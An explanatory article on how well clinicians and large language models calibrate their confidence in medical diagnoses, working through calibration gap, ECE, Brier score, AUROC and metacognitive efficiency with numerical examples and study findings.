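# Calibration of clinicians and of language models in medical judgement

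## What does it mean to be well calibrated about a diagnosis?

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a person or computer program is and how often they are right. Suppose a doctor diagnoses ten patients and says each time that she is 90% sure, and later tests show that seven of the diagnoses were correct. Her calibration gap is her confidence minus her accuracy, 90% minus 70%, or 20 percentage points. The gap is positive, so she was overconfident. With the same seven correct diagnoses, she would have been well calibrated if she had said 70% each time, and underconfident by 20 points if she had said 50%.

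Ten cases are too few to show that a doctor is poorly calibrated. A doctor whose diagnoses are right 90% of the time will still, by chance, get seven or fewer right in about one set of ten out of fourteen. A single mistake doesn't show poor calibration either, since a diagnosis held with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. Calibration is a property of a long run of judgements. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if the average forecast over the year is a 60% chance of rain and it rains on 60% of the days.

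A doctor can have an average gap of zero and still be poorly calibrated, for example if she is 20 points overconfident on hard cases and 20 points underconfident on an equal number of easy ones. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, worried about such errors cancelling out when they tested trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. A stricter standard requires confidence to match accuracy at every level, so that she is right in about 90% of the cases where she says 90% and about 60% of those where she says 60%. Both standards require confidence to be expressed as a number. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, point out that nobody can check whether a physician who feels "somewhat confident" is overconfident, because those words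 don't correspond to a particular success rate.

### Accuracy and discrimination

A poor diagnostician can be perfectly calibrated. A student who gets four out of ten difficult cases right, and says "40%" each time, has no gap between confidence and accuracy. A consultant who is right in 95 cases out of 100 but claims only 75% confidence is underconfident by 20 percentage points, yet any patient would still prefer the consultant. Good calibration helps other people judge how far to rely on a diagnostician, but it doesn't make the diagnoses more accurate.

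Discrimination is how well a judge's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident the judge is on average. Suppose a doctor knows from her records that she is right 70% of the time, so she says "70%" about every patient. She is perfectly calibrated, but three of her next ten diagnoses will probably be wrong, and no one can tell from her confidence which three. AI systems can have the same defect. On some of the datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

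A person can also be poorly calibrated yet reliably more confident when right than when wrong. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who answers general-knowledge questions and is right 60% of the time, giving 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her confidence averages 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, but a colleague who knew her habits could catch every mistake by rechecking only the answers marked 80%. *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much weaker form of this pattern in 52 French physicians who sorted 60 written headache cases into urgent and non-urgent. The physicians were overconfident on average, but their confidence distinguished their right decisions from their wrong ones reasonably well.

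Researchers use the terms in this area inconsistently. Psychologists call discrimination "resolution" or "metacognitive sensitivity", and they often call over- or underconfidence "bias". Some authors use "calibration" for both properties. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a review of 77 studies by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, found that some researchers had measured calibration as confidence minus accuracy, some as the difference in confidence between correct and incorrect diagnoses, and some as a correlation. Two studies of similar doctors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "calibration" even when their data are consistent.

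Researchers also dispute whether calibration or discrimination matters more in a physician. According to Fraundorf and colleagues, one camp sees overconfidence as the main danger because doctors often don't find out about their errors. The other camp, associated with the medical education researchers Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, replies that a working physician needs to notice the particular patient with whom she should slow down, which takes discrimination, and rarely needs to know her overall success rate. Fraundorf and colleagues think both properties are valuable and that nobody has compared them properly. One practical difference is that a consistent calibration error can be corrected. If a doctor is always 20 points too sure, anyone who knows this can subtract 20 points. But if she says "70%" about every patient, no adjustment to that number will show which patients need more care.

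### Confidence in a diagnosis and the probability of a disease

So far, confidence has meant the chance that one's own diagnosis is right. Much of medicine relies on a different number, the probability that a patient has a particular disease. Doctors call this the pretest probability before a test result is known and the post-test probability afterwards, and they use it to decide what to do next. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) observes that a 20% probability of pneumonia may mean something very different to a clinician from a 90% probability, even if pneumonia is ranked as the most likely diagnosis both times.

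A doctor's confidence in her diagnosis and her estimate of the probability of a disease can be the same number when that disease is the one she thinks most likely. If she says "I am 80% sure this is pneumonia", she has stated both. For diseases she thinks unlikely, the two numbers differ, and the direction of the error can reverse. For example, if her estimate of the probability of a disease is too low, she is overconfident that the patient doesn't have it.

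If two of 100 patients with chest pain have a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and a doctor gives each patient a 10% chance of having one, she overestimates the probability of the disease fivefold. But her verdict for each patient would be "no embolism", with 90% confidence, and she would be right about 98 of them. She is therefore underconfident in her verdicts by eight percentage points. So a study which finds that doctors overestimate the probability of disease does not show that they are overconfident, and for uncommon diseases it may show that they are underconfident.

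A doctor can also be more or less sure of a probability estimate itself. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, asked separately for an estimate and for confidence in it. They described a rapid COVID-19 test that detects 90% of infected people and correctly clears 99% of healthy ones, and asked how likely it was that a patient with a positive result had the disease. The correct answer was only 26% because few of the people tested were infected. The answer implies a rate of about 40 in every 10,000. Of those 40, 36 test positive, but so do about 100 of the 9,960 healthy people, so 36 of roughly 136 positive results are correct.

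Of the 681 respondents, most of them medical students and only 156 practising physicians, 15% came within five points of the right figure. More than a third answered close to 90%, apparently mistaking the share of infected people whom the test detects for the share of positive results that are true. Respondents' median confidence in their estimate was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. They set their confidence by adjusting the width of a band of uncertainty, so the 80 does not mean they expected to be right 80% of the time. Still, they misjudged the probability of disease and trusted their estimates too much. Someone can make the first error without the second. A respondent who answered 90% but said they were more or less guessing would have overestimated the probability by 64 points without being overconfident.

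Doctors also use "confidence" to describe how sure they are of their diagnostic approach. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (2026) reports that physicians could remain highly confident in their approach while quite unsure of the final diagnosis. A doctor who says she feels confident about a patient may only mean that she knows which test to order next.

### What each error costs

Doctors stop investigating when they feel sure enough, so poor calibration can lead them to stop too early or too late. Suppose a hospital asks its doctors to get a second opinion whenever they are less than 80% sure. A doctor who always says she is 90% sure, but is right seven times in ten, never asks for one, so for every ten patients, three wrong diagnoses go straight to treatment. A colleague who always says 60%, but is right nine times in ten, asks for ten second opinions, nine of which don't change the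 diagnosis.

The first failure is usually called premature closure, in which the physician stops considering alternatives too early. Kuhn and colleagues connect it with overconfidence and cite earlier work in which more confident physicians asked for fewer diagnostic tests. In the literature that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, confidence was also associated with less willingness to admit mistakes. An overconfident physician can mislead colleagues too, since teams tend to listen to whoever sounds surest. Experience does not reliably correct overconfidence. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die, and a doctor who hears nothing more about it can easily assume the diagnosis was right.

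Underconfidence can lead a clinician whose diagnosis is already correct to order unnecessary tests and delay treatment. One study in the review found that less confident US hospital physicians ordered more tests. Extra tests carry risks too. As the COVID-19 example shows, if almost nobody in a group has the disease, most positive results will be false alarms, and each one may lead to more investigation. An underconfident junior doctor may also keep quiet in a meeting when she is the only person who has noticed a problem.

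The evidence that underconfident doctors also refer more patients to specialists is weak, though the idea is plausible. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study that linked *higher* confidence to more referrals, perhaps because a doctor who is sure that a patient has a heart condition is also sure that a cardiologist should see him. They found unnecessary medication associated with overconfidence in one study and with underconfidence in another. Much of this work is correlational, so it cannot establish that confidence caused the behaviour. It is reasonable to think that overconfidence leads to premature closure and underconfidence to needless testing, but the number of referrals a doctor makes is not a reliable measure of confidence.

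Much the same problems arise when the advice comes from software. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* warns that an overconfident model can make unsafe recommendations, and that clinicians can find an underconfident one less useful and stop trusting it.

### Language models, and the claim to test

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a piece of text will continue. Given a description of a patient and a question, it calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Further training steers it towards answers that people find helpful. Its answers are fluent because it has learned the patterns of medical prose, which are much the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.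 *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* notes that a model may present an answer confidently even when the underlying probabilities are very uncertain. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number may not solve this, since the number is usually generated in the same way as the rest of the text. The researcher Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive, for *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), that he had seen models attach the same numerical confidence to a patient whose context was missing from their training as to a textbook case. Calling a model overconfident therefore means that its confidence figures are too high for its results, and doesn't imply that it feels certain.

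Aiyer and colleagues found studies of underconfident clinicians as well as overconfident ones, and Bentegeac (2025) found that chatbots answering medical questions tended to be overconfident. These findings count against the generalisation that doctors are overconfident, with a positive calibration gap, and language models are underconfident, with a negative one.

The same model can be underconfident in some cases and overconfident in others. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model was right every time under most conditions, with confidence typically between 75% and 85%, so it was mildly underconfident. In cases of moderate Alzheimer-type decline with conflicting signs that pointed to depression, it was right in four runs out of nine, but its confidence still averaged 73%. Nine runs are very few, but a doctor would most have wanted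 a warning in these cases.

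## How is calibration scored?

Every measure of calibration uses the judge's confidence in each case and whether the answer was right. The measures summarise this information differently, so they can rank the same two judges in opposite orders.

Suppose a doctor and a language model diagnose the same 100 vignettes (written patient cases used to test diagnosis). The doctor says she is 90% sure in 50 cases and gets 35 right. In the other 50, she says she is 70% sure and gets 25 right. The model gives 80% confidence in 50 cases and gets 48 right. In the other 50, it gives 70% confidence and gets 42 right.

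| Measure | Doctor | Model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Calibration gap | +20 points | −15 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.109 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 |

### Calibration gap, reliability diagram and ECE

The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. The doctor's mean confidence is 80% and her accuracy 60%, so her gap is +20 points. The model's is 75% minus 90%, or −15 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average.

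A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, shows such errors. It groups answers by confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its confidence, so a perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Both of the doctor's points lie 20 percentage points below it (70% right at 90% confidence, 50% right at 70%). The model's lie 16 and 14 percentage points above it. Merkle warns in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that calibration curves can mislead because they don't account for how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may come from only three cases.

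Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

The doctor's ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.20, and the model's is ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.14 = 0.15. ECE ignores the sign of each error, so opposite errors in different groups can't cancel, but the result doesn't show whether the judge was overconfident or underconfident.

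ECE also does not measure discrimination, so it can give a better score to the less useful judge. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary models. The first gives 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. The second is right 80% of the time and gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is worse, at 0.16, even though only the second model's confidence helps a user find the mistakes.

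### Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. When the doctor is right at 90% confidence, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. When she is wrong at 90%, it is 0.81. At 70% confidence the figures are 0.09 and 0.49. Her total is therefore

35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 25 × 0.09 + 25 × 0.49 = 27,

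and dividing by 100 cases gives 0.27. The same steps give the model 0.109.

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The doctor's 15 errors at 90% account for 12.15 of her total of 27. Squaring also gives doctors the best expected score when they report their true confidence. A doctor who knows she has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if she says 90%.

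The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared distance between confidence and accuracy within each group, so a high value is bad, despite the name. For the doctor it is 0.2² = 0.04. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the judge's overall accuracy. The doctor's groups were right 70% and 50% of the time, each 10 points from her overall 60%, so her resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times the overall error rate, which for the doctor is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives her a total of 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.27. The model's total is 0.0226 − 0.0036 + 0.09 = 0.109.

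Of the 0.161 difference between the two scores, 0.15 comes from the uncertainty term, which depends only on accuracy and not on calibration. If the doctor said 70% and 50% instead of 90% and 70%, she would be perfectly calibrated but would still score 0.23, more than twice the model's score. A Brier score has to be split into its three parts to show which of two judges is better calibrated.

### AUROC and metacognitive efficiency

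AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The doctor's 60 correct and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 875 of them and 1,150 are ties, so her AUROC is (875 + 575) ÷ 2,400 = 0.60. The model's answers form 900 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 384 and 432 are ties, which gives 0.67. Neither score is far above 0.5, the value when confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

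AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so it does not measure calibration. The overconfident person in the first section who gave 90% to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

AUROC also tends to rise with accuracy. Someone who is guessing can't tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, as Fleming and Lau point out, but someone with good evidence for an answer can use that evidence to judge how likely the answer is to be right. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found that AUROC and four other common measures of discrimination all rose substantially when the same kind of task became easier. The model's higher AUROC in the example may therefore reflect only its higher accuracy.

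Metacognitive efficiency is an attempt to remove this influence. It compares a judge's discrimination with the best that an equally accurate judge could achieve, and it applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient needs urgent care. The calculation starts with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the judge tells the two kinds of case apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

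The hit rate is the share of urgent cases that the judge calls urgent, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-urgent cases the judge calls urgent. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the study of 60 headache vignettes by Lakhlifi and colleagues, physicians on average recognised 72% of the urgent cases and gave false alarms on 15% of the others. A physician with those rates would have a d′ of z(72%) − z(15%), which is 0.58 − (−1.04), or about 1.6.

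Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. At an efficiency of 1, the judge's confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret an efficiency of 0.7 to mean that the confidence ratings don't reflect 30% of that evidence.

Suppose the 100 vignettes had been choices between urgent and non-urgent, half of each, and neither judge favoured either answer. Under the standard assumptions, an ideal judge who used two confidence levels equally often would have an AUROC of 0.56 if right 60% of the time, and 0.75 if right 90% of the time. The doctor's AUROC of 0.60 is above the ideal for her accuracy, and the model's 0.67 is below the ideal for its accuracy. Their efficiencies are about 1.7 and 0.56, so the doctor now looks better than the model on the same data.

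A ratio above 1 is better than an ideal judge would achieve. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), it means that confidence draws on information beyond what drove the answer, as when a doctor notices a telling symptom after committing to a diagnosis. But a mixture of easy and hard cases can also inflate the ratio, because the method assumes that all cases are about equally hard. So can chance when there are only 100 cases.

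Such reversals also occur in real data. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) three simple tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC closely followed how easy each task was for the model, and in one comparison across tasks DeepSeek had the higher AUROC but Mistral had the higher efficiency. The physicians in the headache study had a lower average efficiency, 0.598, but this doesn't show that they know their own errors less well than the models do, because classifying sentences is a very different task from triaging headaches.

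Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed data from 6,912 people and concluded that no current measure, including efficiency, is fully independent of task performance. Efficiency also doesn't suit open-ended diagnosis, where the judge can name any disease. Cacioli argues that forcing such answers into the formula pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the judge's real ability. In his own paper he instead measured how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is removed by knowing the judge's confidence. By that measure, the doctor's confidence in the example removes about 3% of the uncertainty and the model's about 7%, so the model is ahead again.

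### How many cases, and how to group them

With 100 cases, the doctor's gap of +20 points has a margin of error of about nine points. The margin would be about 30 points with ten cases and just over one point with 5,000 questions.

ECE is also misleading on small samples, because it counts every chance deviation as an error. A perfectly calibrated doctor who says 70% in ten cases usually won't get exactly seven right, and her ECE will average about 0.11. With 50 cases it will average about 0.05, and with 1,000 about 0.01. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) compared several ways of calculating ECE and advises against measuring calibration on small samples, because every method performed badly on them.

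The score also depends on how answers are grouped. In the example each judge used only two confidence levels, so the groups were obvious. When confidence takes many values, researchers divide the scale into bins, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) notes that 15 bins of equal width became customary. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a doctor states 90% and 70% confidence equally often, but is right in 70% of her 90% cases and 90% of her 70% cases. Her ECE is 0.20 if the two levels fall in separate bins, and zero if they share one. Narrow bins contain fewer answers each, so chance affects the score more. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers, so a number that suits one study may not suit another of a different size. Language models also favour round numbers. Cacioli cites a study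 in which three values made up more than 78% of the confidence figures models gave on a scale from 0 to 100, so most of the 15 bins would have been almost empty.

Measures of efficiency also need a lot of data. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing individuals, and even then a person's score can change considerably from one day to the next. The correlation between days was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. An efficiency score based on 60 vignettes is therefore a poor measure of an individual physician, although the average over a group can still be informative.

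### Confidence scales and disputed diagnoses

The gap, ECE and the Brier score all treat confidence as a probability. In many studies, doctors rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and researchers convert a 9 to 90%. If a doctor who gives a 9 means only that she is very sure, and doctors who give a 9 are right 70% of the time, the resulting 20 points of overconfidence may be due more to the conversion than to the doctors. AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings.

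Labels at the ends of the scale reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the headache study, physicians marked a line that ran from "I make my decision randomly", which counted as 50%, to "I am sure of my decision", which counted as 100%. The line showed no numbers, to avoid steering the answers. A mark halfway along counted as 75%, whether or not the physician would have named that figure.

A confidence scale that starts at 50% makes sense when there are two possible answers, since anyone who thinks their answer is less likely than the alternative should switch. With five options, the lowest sensible confidence is 20%, and an open-ended diagnosis has no obvious minimum above zero. Other studies ask for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a particular statement is true. If the statement is "this patient has pneumonia", average confidence minus the share of patients with pneumonia shows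 whether doctors overestimate how likely the disease is. As the first section explained, this is different from overconfidence.

All these measures also depend on knowing which answers were right. To allow for disagreement, Lakhlifi and colleagues scored every vignette twice, once against official guidelines and once against the majority of participants. The overall results were nearly identical, but on at least one vignette only 14 of the 52 physicians agreed with the guidelines. If the reference diagnosis in such a case is wrong, physicians who were confident and correct are scored as overconfident. In the worked example, if the reference diagnosis were wrong in ten cases that the doctor got right, those errors would account for half of her gap.

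Automatic marking can reject many of a model's correct answers. Cacioli compared his marking program with human judgements of 1,200 answers and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Fixing this raised the models' measured accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 points. It also moved one of the four models from first to third when they were ranked by how informative their confidence was.

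### Hard cases, easy cases and random error

Accuracy limits how overconfident or underconfident a judge can be. The doctor is right 60% of the time, so her gap can't exceed +40 points. The model's can't exceed +10, because it is right 90% of the time. A judge who is never right can't be underconfident, and one who is always right can't be overconfident. The model in the first section was always right under most conditions, so it could not have been overconfident there. A scale that starts at 50% limits underconfidence further. The doctor could then be underconfident by at most 10 points, and a judge who did no better than chance could not be underconfident at all.

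These limits contribute to the hard-easy effect, a well-known finding that people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. When questions have two possible answers, the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence comes at an accuracy of about 75%. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports the same pattern in people's estimates of their overall performance. Many psychologists attributed the effect to flaws in reasoning, such as searching memory mainly for evidence that supports the answer already chosen.

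Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error in the ratings can produce similar patterns without any such flaw. Imagine a doctor whose private sense of confidence is perfectly calibrated. She feels 80% sure about 100 cases and gets 80 right, and feels 60% sure about another 100 and gets 60 right. But she reports her confidence imprecisely: half the time she gives the right figure, a quarter of the time it is 20 points too high, and a quarter of the time 20 points too low. Sorting the cases by the confidence she reported gives this result:

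| Reported confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 80% | 75 | 55 | 73% |
| 60% | 75 | 50 | 67% |
| 40% | 25 | 15 | 60% |

Random errors in reported confidence can make a clinician look miscalibrated even when her average confidence and her accuracy are both 70%. For example, she might look 20 points overconfident when she says 100% and 20 points underconfident when she says 40%. Her 100% reports all come from cases where she felt 80% sure and erred upwards. If a researcher instead sorts the same cases by how likely she really was to be right, the errors average out and the miscalibration disappears. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three published studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how the researcher sorted them.

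The ends of the scale then turn this noise into a hard-easy effect. When the doctor is certain to be right, her reports can't err upwards, because the scale stops at 100%. With the same errors as before, they average 95%, and she looks five points underconfident. When she is guessing between two answers on a scale that starts at 50%, her reports can't err downwards, so they average 55% and she looks five points overconfident. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) used almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory to estimate that this effect adds about six points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and six points of underconfidence at 100%.

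Luck adds to the hard-easy effect even when people report their confidence accurately. Suppose a perfectly calibrated doctor takes several tests of 20 cases and says 75% throughout. On one test she happens to get 17 right, so it looks easy and she looks ten points underconfident. On another she gets 13 right, so it looks hard and she looks ten points overconfident. The same luck determines both how hard the test seems and how overconfident she seems. Merkle proved that a hard-easy effect must appear whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle concluded that nearly all judges in realistic experiments, from the perfectly calibrated to those who answer at random, will show the effect.

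The headache study contains a likely example. The more accurate physicians were less overconfident, with a correlation of −0.69, but this doesn't show that better doctors know their limits better. Confidence was practically unrelated to accuracy across the 52 physicians, so subtracting accuracy from confidence necessarily produces a negative correlation between accuracy and overconfidence. The spread of the scores in this study implies a correlation of about −0.7. Luck over 60 vignettes could also account for much of the difference in accuracy between physicians.

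Calibration scores also depend on how the questions were chosen. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 sets of results from general-knowledge tests with two possible answers. In 35 of them, the researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined field, such as all German cities above a certain size. Average confidence in these was 73% and accuracy was 72%. In the other 95, the researchers had picked the questions in some other way or hadn't explained how. Average confidence was again 73%, but accuracy was 64%. Juslin and colleagues suspect that people who write tests favour surprising facts, which people get wrong when they use reasoning that usually works. A set of vignettes taken from published case reports could have the same fault, since journals tend to publish unusual cases.

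Such corrections shrank the hard-easy effect in Juslin and colleagues' own data. Before correction, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every ten-point fall in accuracy. After corrections for the ends of the scale and for luck, it rose by 2.0 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Other researchers disagreed that overconfidence was an illusion. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) criticizes Erev and colleagues, and the psychologist Gideon Keren argued in 1997 that the evidence ruled out a purely statistical explanation. Juslin and colleagues' review also left out tasks on which the participants had professional experience, so it can't settle the question for doctors.

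Overconfidence is hard to dismiss as an artefact when accuracy is above 75% on a scale that starts at 50%, because the artefacts behind the hard-easy effect push results towards underconfidence in that range. Juslin and colleagues found no study with randomly drawn questions that reported significant overconfidence at that level of accuracy. The physicians in the headache study were right 78.6% of the time and were still overconfident by 8.9 points. Their cases were not a random sample of patients, but the hard-easy effect can't explain their overconfidence.

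### Comparing a doctor with a model

Studies of physicians and studies of language models tend to score calibration differently. Most earlier studies of physicians' confidence used fewer than ten cases, according to Lakhlifi and colleagues, and reported a calibration gap or a correlation between confidence and accuracy. They seldom measured discrimination separately, as Lakhlifi and colleagues had noted in their earlier survey on medical statistics. A correlation can't reveal overconfidence, because it stays the same if every doctor adds 20 points to every rating. Recruiting more doctors doesn't make up for having few cases. If one vignette out of eight is misleading and everyone gets it wrong, the group's accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points whether there are 20 doctors or 2,000.

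Studies of models usually report ECE or AUROC over thousands of questions. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 trials for each estimate, and Cacioli's dataset contained 224,000. Chance has little effect on results from samples this large, but the results may have little relevance to patients, and ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A gap of +15 points from eight vignettes and an ECE of 0.15 from 10,000 exam questions are different quantities.

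Comparing two judges with the same measure on the same cases can still mislead if one is much more accurate. In the worked example the doctor is overconfident and the model underconfident, which fits the common generalisation. But the vignettes were harder for the doctor, who got 60% right, than for the model, which got 90% right. In Juslin and colleagues' randomly drawn general-knowledge questions, the trend line shows about seven points of overconfidence at 60% accuracy and nine points of underconfidence at 90%. If that pattern carried over to diagnosis, it would account for 16 of the 35 points between the doctor's gap and the model's, without any difference in how the two judge their own answers.

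A fair comparison therefore has to report accuracy next to every calibration figure. Researchers should also compare the doctor and the model on sets of cases where the two are about equally accurate. They should pick those sets using one batch of answers and measure calibration on another, because otherwise chance will produce an artificial hard-easy effect. The cases should resemble the patients whom doctors actually see. The doctor and the model should get the same information and the same question, and both should give their confidence as a percentage chance of being right, though the next section shows that they may not arrive at that number in comparable ways. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which came from the model. The results should include a reliability diagram and a measure of discrimination as well as the gap.

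The number of cases is the hardest requirement to meet. Measuring the example doctor's gap to within five points would take about 350 vignettes, more than most physicians will agree to read. Researchers can divide a large set among many doctors, but this measures the gap reliably only for the group, and some doctors may be far more overconfident than the average.

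## How is a confidence figure obtained from a doctor and from a model?

Researchers can learn how sure a doctor is of a diagnosis only by asking her, and the form of the question affects her answer. They can ask a language model too, but they can also calculate its confidence from its word probabilities, from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or from its internal activity. These methods can give very different figures for a single answer.

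### Questions for doctors

The simplest method is to have the doctor name a diagnosis and rate her confidence in it. A scale from 0 to 10 is quick to use, but its steps are coarse. A doctor who knows she is right in 96% of routine cases has to choose between 9 and 10. If the researcher reads these as 90% and 100%, the doctor will look either six points underconfident or four points overconfident. A percentage scale lets her say 96% and makes it clearer that the number means a chance of being right. Marking an unnumbered line, as in the headache study, also allows fine distinctions, but the researcher has to convert each mark into a probability.

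Researchers can instead ask the doctor to divide 100% among several diagnoses. Suppose she rates each possible cause of a patient's breathlessness separately, and gives pneumonia 70%, heart failure 40%, a pulmonary embolism 30% and anything else 20%. These add up to 160%, but should total 100% if only one of them is the cause. Scaling them down to 100% reduces pneumonia to 44%. If pneumonia is the cause in 55% of such cases, she looks 15 points overconfident on the separate rating and 11 points underconfident on the scaled one. The scaled figure also depends on which options are listed. Without "anything else", pneumonia would get 50%. Dividing 100% among diagnoses is useful because it shows how much probability she gave to the correct disease when it was only her second choice.

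A third approach is to ask the doctor after a test how many cases she got right. Her estimate may not match her ratings for individual cases. If she gave 80% confidence in each of 20 cases, the ratings imply 16 correct diagnoses, but she may estimate 13 because the test felt hard. Lucky guesses can also make her look underconfident. On a 20-question test with five options per question, a doctor who knows ten answers and guesses the rest will get about 12 right. If she counts only the ten she knew, her estimate will be ten percentage points too low. An estimated total also can't measure discrimination, because it doesn't show which cases she doubted.

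### Stated confidence

Asking a model for a number is the closest equivalent to asking a doctor for one. It works with any chatbot and needs no access to the model's internals. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, requested the answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 in a single reply, which takes only a few extra words. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* used two requests. The model first explained and gave its answer, and the researchers then sent the question and answer back to it for a rating.

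The model may not use the scale as intended. The instruction in the two-step prompt was to "rate the uncertainty" of the answer, yet a score of 100 meant certainty. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a test on children's wrist X-rays, GPT-4o mostly gave high confidence when it reported a fracture and low confidence when it reported none. It may have been rating the probability of a fracture instead of its confidence in its answer. In the same test, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, so its figures were useless for finding mistakes.

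The prompt can also affect the confidence figure. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* had models assign likelihoods to the brain regions where a patient's seizures might start, and calculated confidence from how concentrated those likelihoods were. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised average confidence by about 14%, and adding examples with reasoning written by an epilepsy specialist raised it by 21%.

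A doctor and a model may arrive at their confidence figures in different ways, even when they answer the same question. A doctor might remember how similar patients turned out. Bentegeac and colleagues found that models' figures were nearly always above 80 and in multiples of five, and suggest that the models may be imitating the way people express confidence. Models from different companies may also use the scale differently, so their scores may differ partly because of style.

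### Token probability

Researchers can also use the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or word fragment) as it wrote its answer. In a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, a model that gives A 70%, B 20%, C 6% and D 4%, and answers A, has a token probability of 70%. The model has to calculate this figure anyway, so it takes almost no extra computation, but not every company makes it available. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models for this reason, and Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues could not get token probabilities for GPT-5 in *When Confidence Fails* (2026).

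Token probability and stated confidence can disagree widely. Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with a statement that there was not enough information. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 97%, but the average token probability of its answers was 28%, barely more than the 25% expected if all four options were equally likely. For GPT-4o the two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, but both were far too high, since it chose one of the wrong options 62% of the time.

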